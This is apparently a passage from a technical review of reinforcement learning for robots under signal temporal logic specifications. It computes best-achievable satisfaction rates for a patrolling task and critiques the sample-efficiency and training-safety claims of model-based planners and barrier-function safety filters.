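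A final satisfaction rate doesn't measure sample efficiency. If one agent reaches a rate of 0.9 after 1,000 episodes and another after 9,000, both score 0.9 at episode 10,000. Measuring sample efficiency requires a learning curve and a target rate fixed in advance. Bozkurt and colleagues plot learning curves that support their claim of faster learning on the tasks they tried, but the curves don't show whether the memory or the reward was responsible.

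### How good could a patrol be?

The first three rows of the table use the same formula, G[0,12](F[0,2] A and F[0,2] B). Their satisfaction rates are easier to interpret when compared with the best rate any policy could achieve. The papers don't give that rate, but the task is small enough to calculate it.

Kalagarla and colleagues describe the motion noise in full. A move succeeds with probability 0.93, and the remaining 0.07 is divided equally between staying put and drifting to either side of the intended direction. Suppose the robot's last two samples were A and B, in either order. The next window then contains both regions whatever happens, so the robot can afford a slip. Its best action is to head back to the other region, with three kinds of outcome:

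- It arrives, with probability 0.93.
- It stays put, with probability 0.023, and its next move must succeed.
- It drifts to a cell beside both regions, with probability 0.047, and its next two moves must succeed.

Let V(n) be the probability of completing the patrol with n moves left. Then

V(n) = 0.93 V(n−1) + 0.0217 V(n−2) + 0.0404 V(n−3)

where V(0) and V(1) are 1 and V(2) is 0.995. This gives V(12) = 0.925.

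Aksaray and colleagues assume in their problem statement that the first window is given, which leaves 12 moves. If that window ends with a move between A and B, and their noise works the same way, the ceiling is 0.925. The reported 0.936 is within sampling error of that ceiling. Their robustness-trained policy was therefore about as good as a patrolling policy can be, so a better algorithm or longer training could hardly have improved it.

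The ceiling is the same on the 36-cell grid because the calculation involves only A, B and the two cells beside them, and all four lie inside both grids. The larger grid only adds cells that the agent can wander into while it learns. The 2020 result of 0.679 is therefore well below the ceiling, though the cause may be the probability reward rather than the flags.

The ceiling is lower in the experiment by Kalagarla and colleagues. Their robot starts at (1.5, 1.5), which is in neither region, and the first window counts. The robot must therefore move to B and then to A without slipping, which has probability 0.93² = 0.865. Multiplying by V(12) gives a ceiling of 0.80, so the agent could not have met a required satisfaction probability of 0.9, even though the formula and grid match those of the 2016 study. Their result of 0.702 reflects the requirement of 0.7 rather than the best the agent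 could do.

### Does a learned model save samples?

Learning how the robot moves should take fewer samples than learning a Q-table with flags, because the designer already knows how the flags change. On the 16-cell grid with nine actions, the agent would have to learn 144 distributions, one for each pair of cell and action, while a Q-table with flags has 768 × 9 = 6,912 entries. If an agent spread 28,000 moves evenly, it would try each pair about 194 times but update each table entry only about four times. With 194 samples, the standard error for a success probability of 0.93 is 0.018. The estimated probabilities could then go into the kind of linear program that Kalagarla and colleagues use to calculate optimal costs.

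Kapoor and colleagues built a version of this idea for continuous motion:

1. The program records trajectories in which the robot acts at random.
2. A neural network learns to predict the change in state from the current state and action.
3. At each step of the actual task, an optimiser proposes many sequences of actions, and the network predicts where each would lead.
4. A monitor scores each predicted trajectory by its robustness.
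5. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again.

The experiments used a cart-pole, a car that must climb out of a valley, a robot arm, a car following an erratic driver, and a parking task. The reported budgets are 2,000 random trajectories each for the valley car and the arm, and 400 each for the car-following and parking tasks. Results are averaged over 30 runs. The arm reached its goal in every run, but an exact binomial calculation still allows a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent.

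These numbers don't show that the method needs fewer samples than model-free methods, even though they look small. Kapoor and colleagues trained no model-free agent on the same formulas, and they give the number of trajectories without their lengths. They base their statement that model-free methods need more samples on earlier work, not on their experiments.

The method also replaces much of the interaction with computation. For the valley car, the planner evaluates 2 × 1,000 sequences of 50 actions, so it makes 100,000 network predictions before each real action. For the arm, it makes 35,000. This much computation is worthwhile if real trials are expensive, but it could be too slow for a robot that has to act many times a second.

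The temporal operators in these formulas have no deadlines, so the experiments do not test the hardest part of STL. The car-following formula is F G(15 < distance < 50), and the planner looks only two steps ahead. On a finite prediction, the robustness of this formula is the margin at the last predicted sample, as it was for Hamilton's pendulum. The planner therefore only optimizes the car's distance two steps ahead. Average robustness was 7.7, with a spread of 5.5. Kapoor and colleagues describe the robustness as consistently positive, but if the results were normally distributed, it would have been negative in about 8 per cent of runs.

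The planner scores only the predicted future, so as it stands it would fail on the patrolling task. A robot in cell C would have no record of whether it had just come from A or B. Adding flags or the last few samples to the predicted trajectory would fix this by letting the monitor evaluate time windows that include both past and future steps.

Reusing the same 400 trajectories for several formulas could also save samples, because the network learns the system's motion independently of the formula. A model-free agent usually needs new training for each formula. Kapoor and colleagues mention this advantage of learned models but used only one formula per system.

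Kapoor and colleagues found that random data collection worked as well as more elaborate exploration on their systems. It may not work as well when the formula concerns places that a randomly moving robot rarely reaches, because the network would then have to predict the robot's motion there from little data. Random acceleration behind an erratic driver would also be dangerous on a real road, and the paper doesn't report how many violations occurred during data collection.

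### What it takes to be safe during training

An agent that starts with no knowledge must sometimes violate the formula to learn what violates it. On the patrolling task, a robot that moves at random almost never satisfies all 13 windows, so the table-based agents must have violated the formula in nearly all early episodes. Methods that avoid these violations rely on something the engineer knows before training.

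Cai and Vasile assume an approximate equation of motion,

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a + d(s)

Here s is the state and a is the action. The engineer knows f and g, but not the disturbance d. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value with an error band, learns d during training. The engineer also writes the safe region as h(s) ≥ 0, where h is a smooth function called a barrier function, and must start the robot inside that region.

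Suppose a robot moves along a line towards a wall at x = 10 metres, so h = 10 − x, and the action sets its speed. The barrier condition limits how fast h may shrink, say to h metres per second. If the robot is 2 metres from the wall and the disturbance pushes it forward at 0.3 ± 0.2 metres per second, the action must be at most 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the agent chooses 3, the program replaces it with 1.5. At the wall, the action must be −0.5 or less. For systems such as a cart-pole, where the action is a force, the condition also includes the rate at which h is changing.

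The filter corrects the agent's actions but doesn't teach it to choose better ones, so the agent may keep choosing actions that need correction. Cai and Vasile therefore replace the reward with a penalty proportional to the correction whenever the filter intervenes. In their pendulum experiment, the corrections shrank sharply with this penalty. The penalty also matters after training, because a policy that relies on the filter could be unsafe without it.

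They tested the method with errors of 25 to 40 per cent in the physical constants. They plot the safety rate, the share of episodes without a safety violation, over ten training runs per task, but don't give the exact rates. The rate was higher with the filter than without it, and higher still when the penalty was added. The method needs more computing time because the program solves an optimisation problem at every step. On the eight tasks, the filter and penalty together added between 11 and 78 per cent to the training time of their main algorithm.

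This safety rate measures only the "always safe" part of the formula. An episode in which the rover avoids the crater but visits none of its ten sites counts as safe, although it violates the full specification. The safety guarantee holds with a stated probability if the error band contains the true disturbance and some allowed action meets the barrier condition. If no allowed action does, the program relaxes the condition, and the guarantee is then only that the rover stays in a region larger than the one the engineer defined as safe.

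Cai and Vasile state that their filter and penalty leave the best policy unchanged because the best policy is safe. But the barrier condition is stricter than safety. In the wall example without a disturbance, a robot that starts at 0 and always moves at the fastest speed the condition permits needs about 3 seconds to come within half a metre of the wall. Without the filter, a robot with a top speed of 10 metres per second could safely do it in 0.95 seconds. The delay is harmless in LTL, which has no deadlines, but it would make the STL requirement F[0,2](x > 9.5) impossible for a robot that could otherwise meet it. The engineer could allow h to shrink faster, but that leaves less room for error near the wall.

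A filter for STL therefore has to take the deadlines into account as well. The 2026 method of Yüksel and colleagues does so by tracking spare time, and the 2021 method of Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya limits exploration according to the time left. The three approaches require different knowledge:

| Method | What the engineer must know | Training episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya | each action's possible outcomes, and which of them are likely | 14.7% |
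| Cai and Vasile | an approximate equation of motion, a smooth disturbance and a barrier function | plotted only, for the safety part |
| Yüksel and colleagues | the robot's top speed, limits on disturbances and on the targets' speed; the robot must be able to move in any direction at once | 0.44% and 4.8% on two formulas |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks differ and the first method only had to satisfy its formula with probability 0.7. At 14.7 per cent, 400,000 episodes include 58,800 violations. With a real drone, an engineer would need a much lower violation rate, far fewer episodes or both.

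Sample efficiency affects safety during training because the number of violations is the violation rate multiplied by the number of episodes. A method that violates its formula in half of 400 episodes causes 200 violations, while a method with a violation rate of 0.44 per cent causes 220 if it needs 50,000 episodes.
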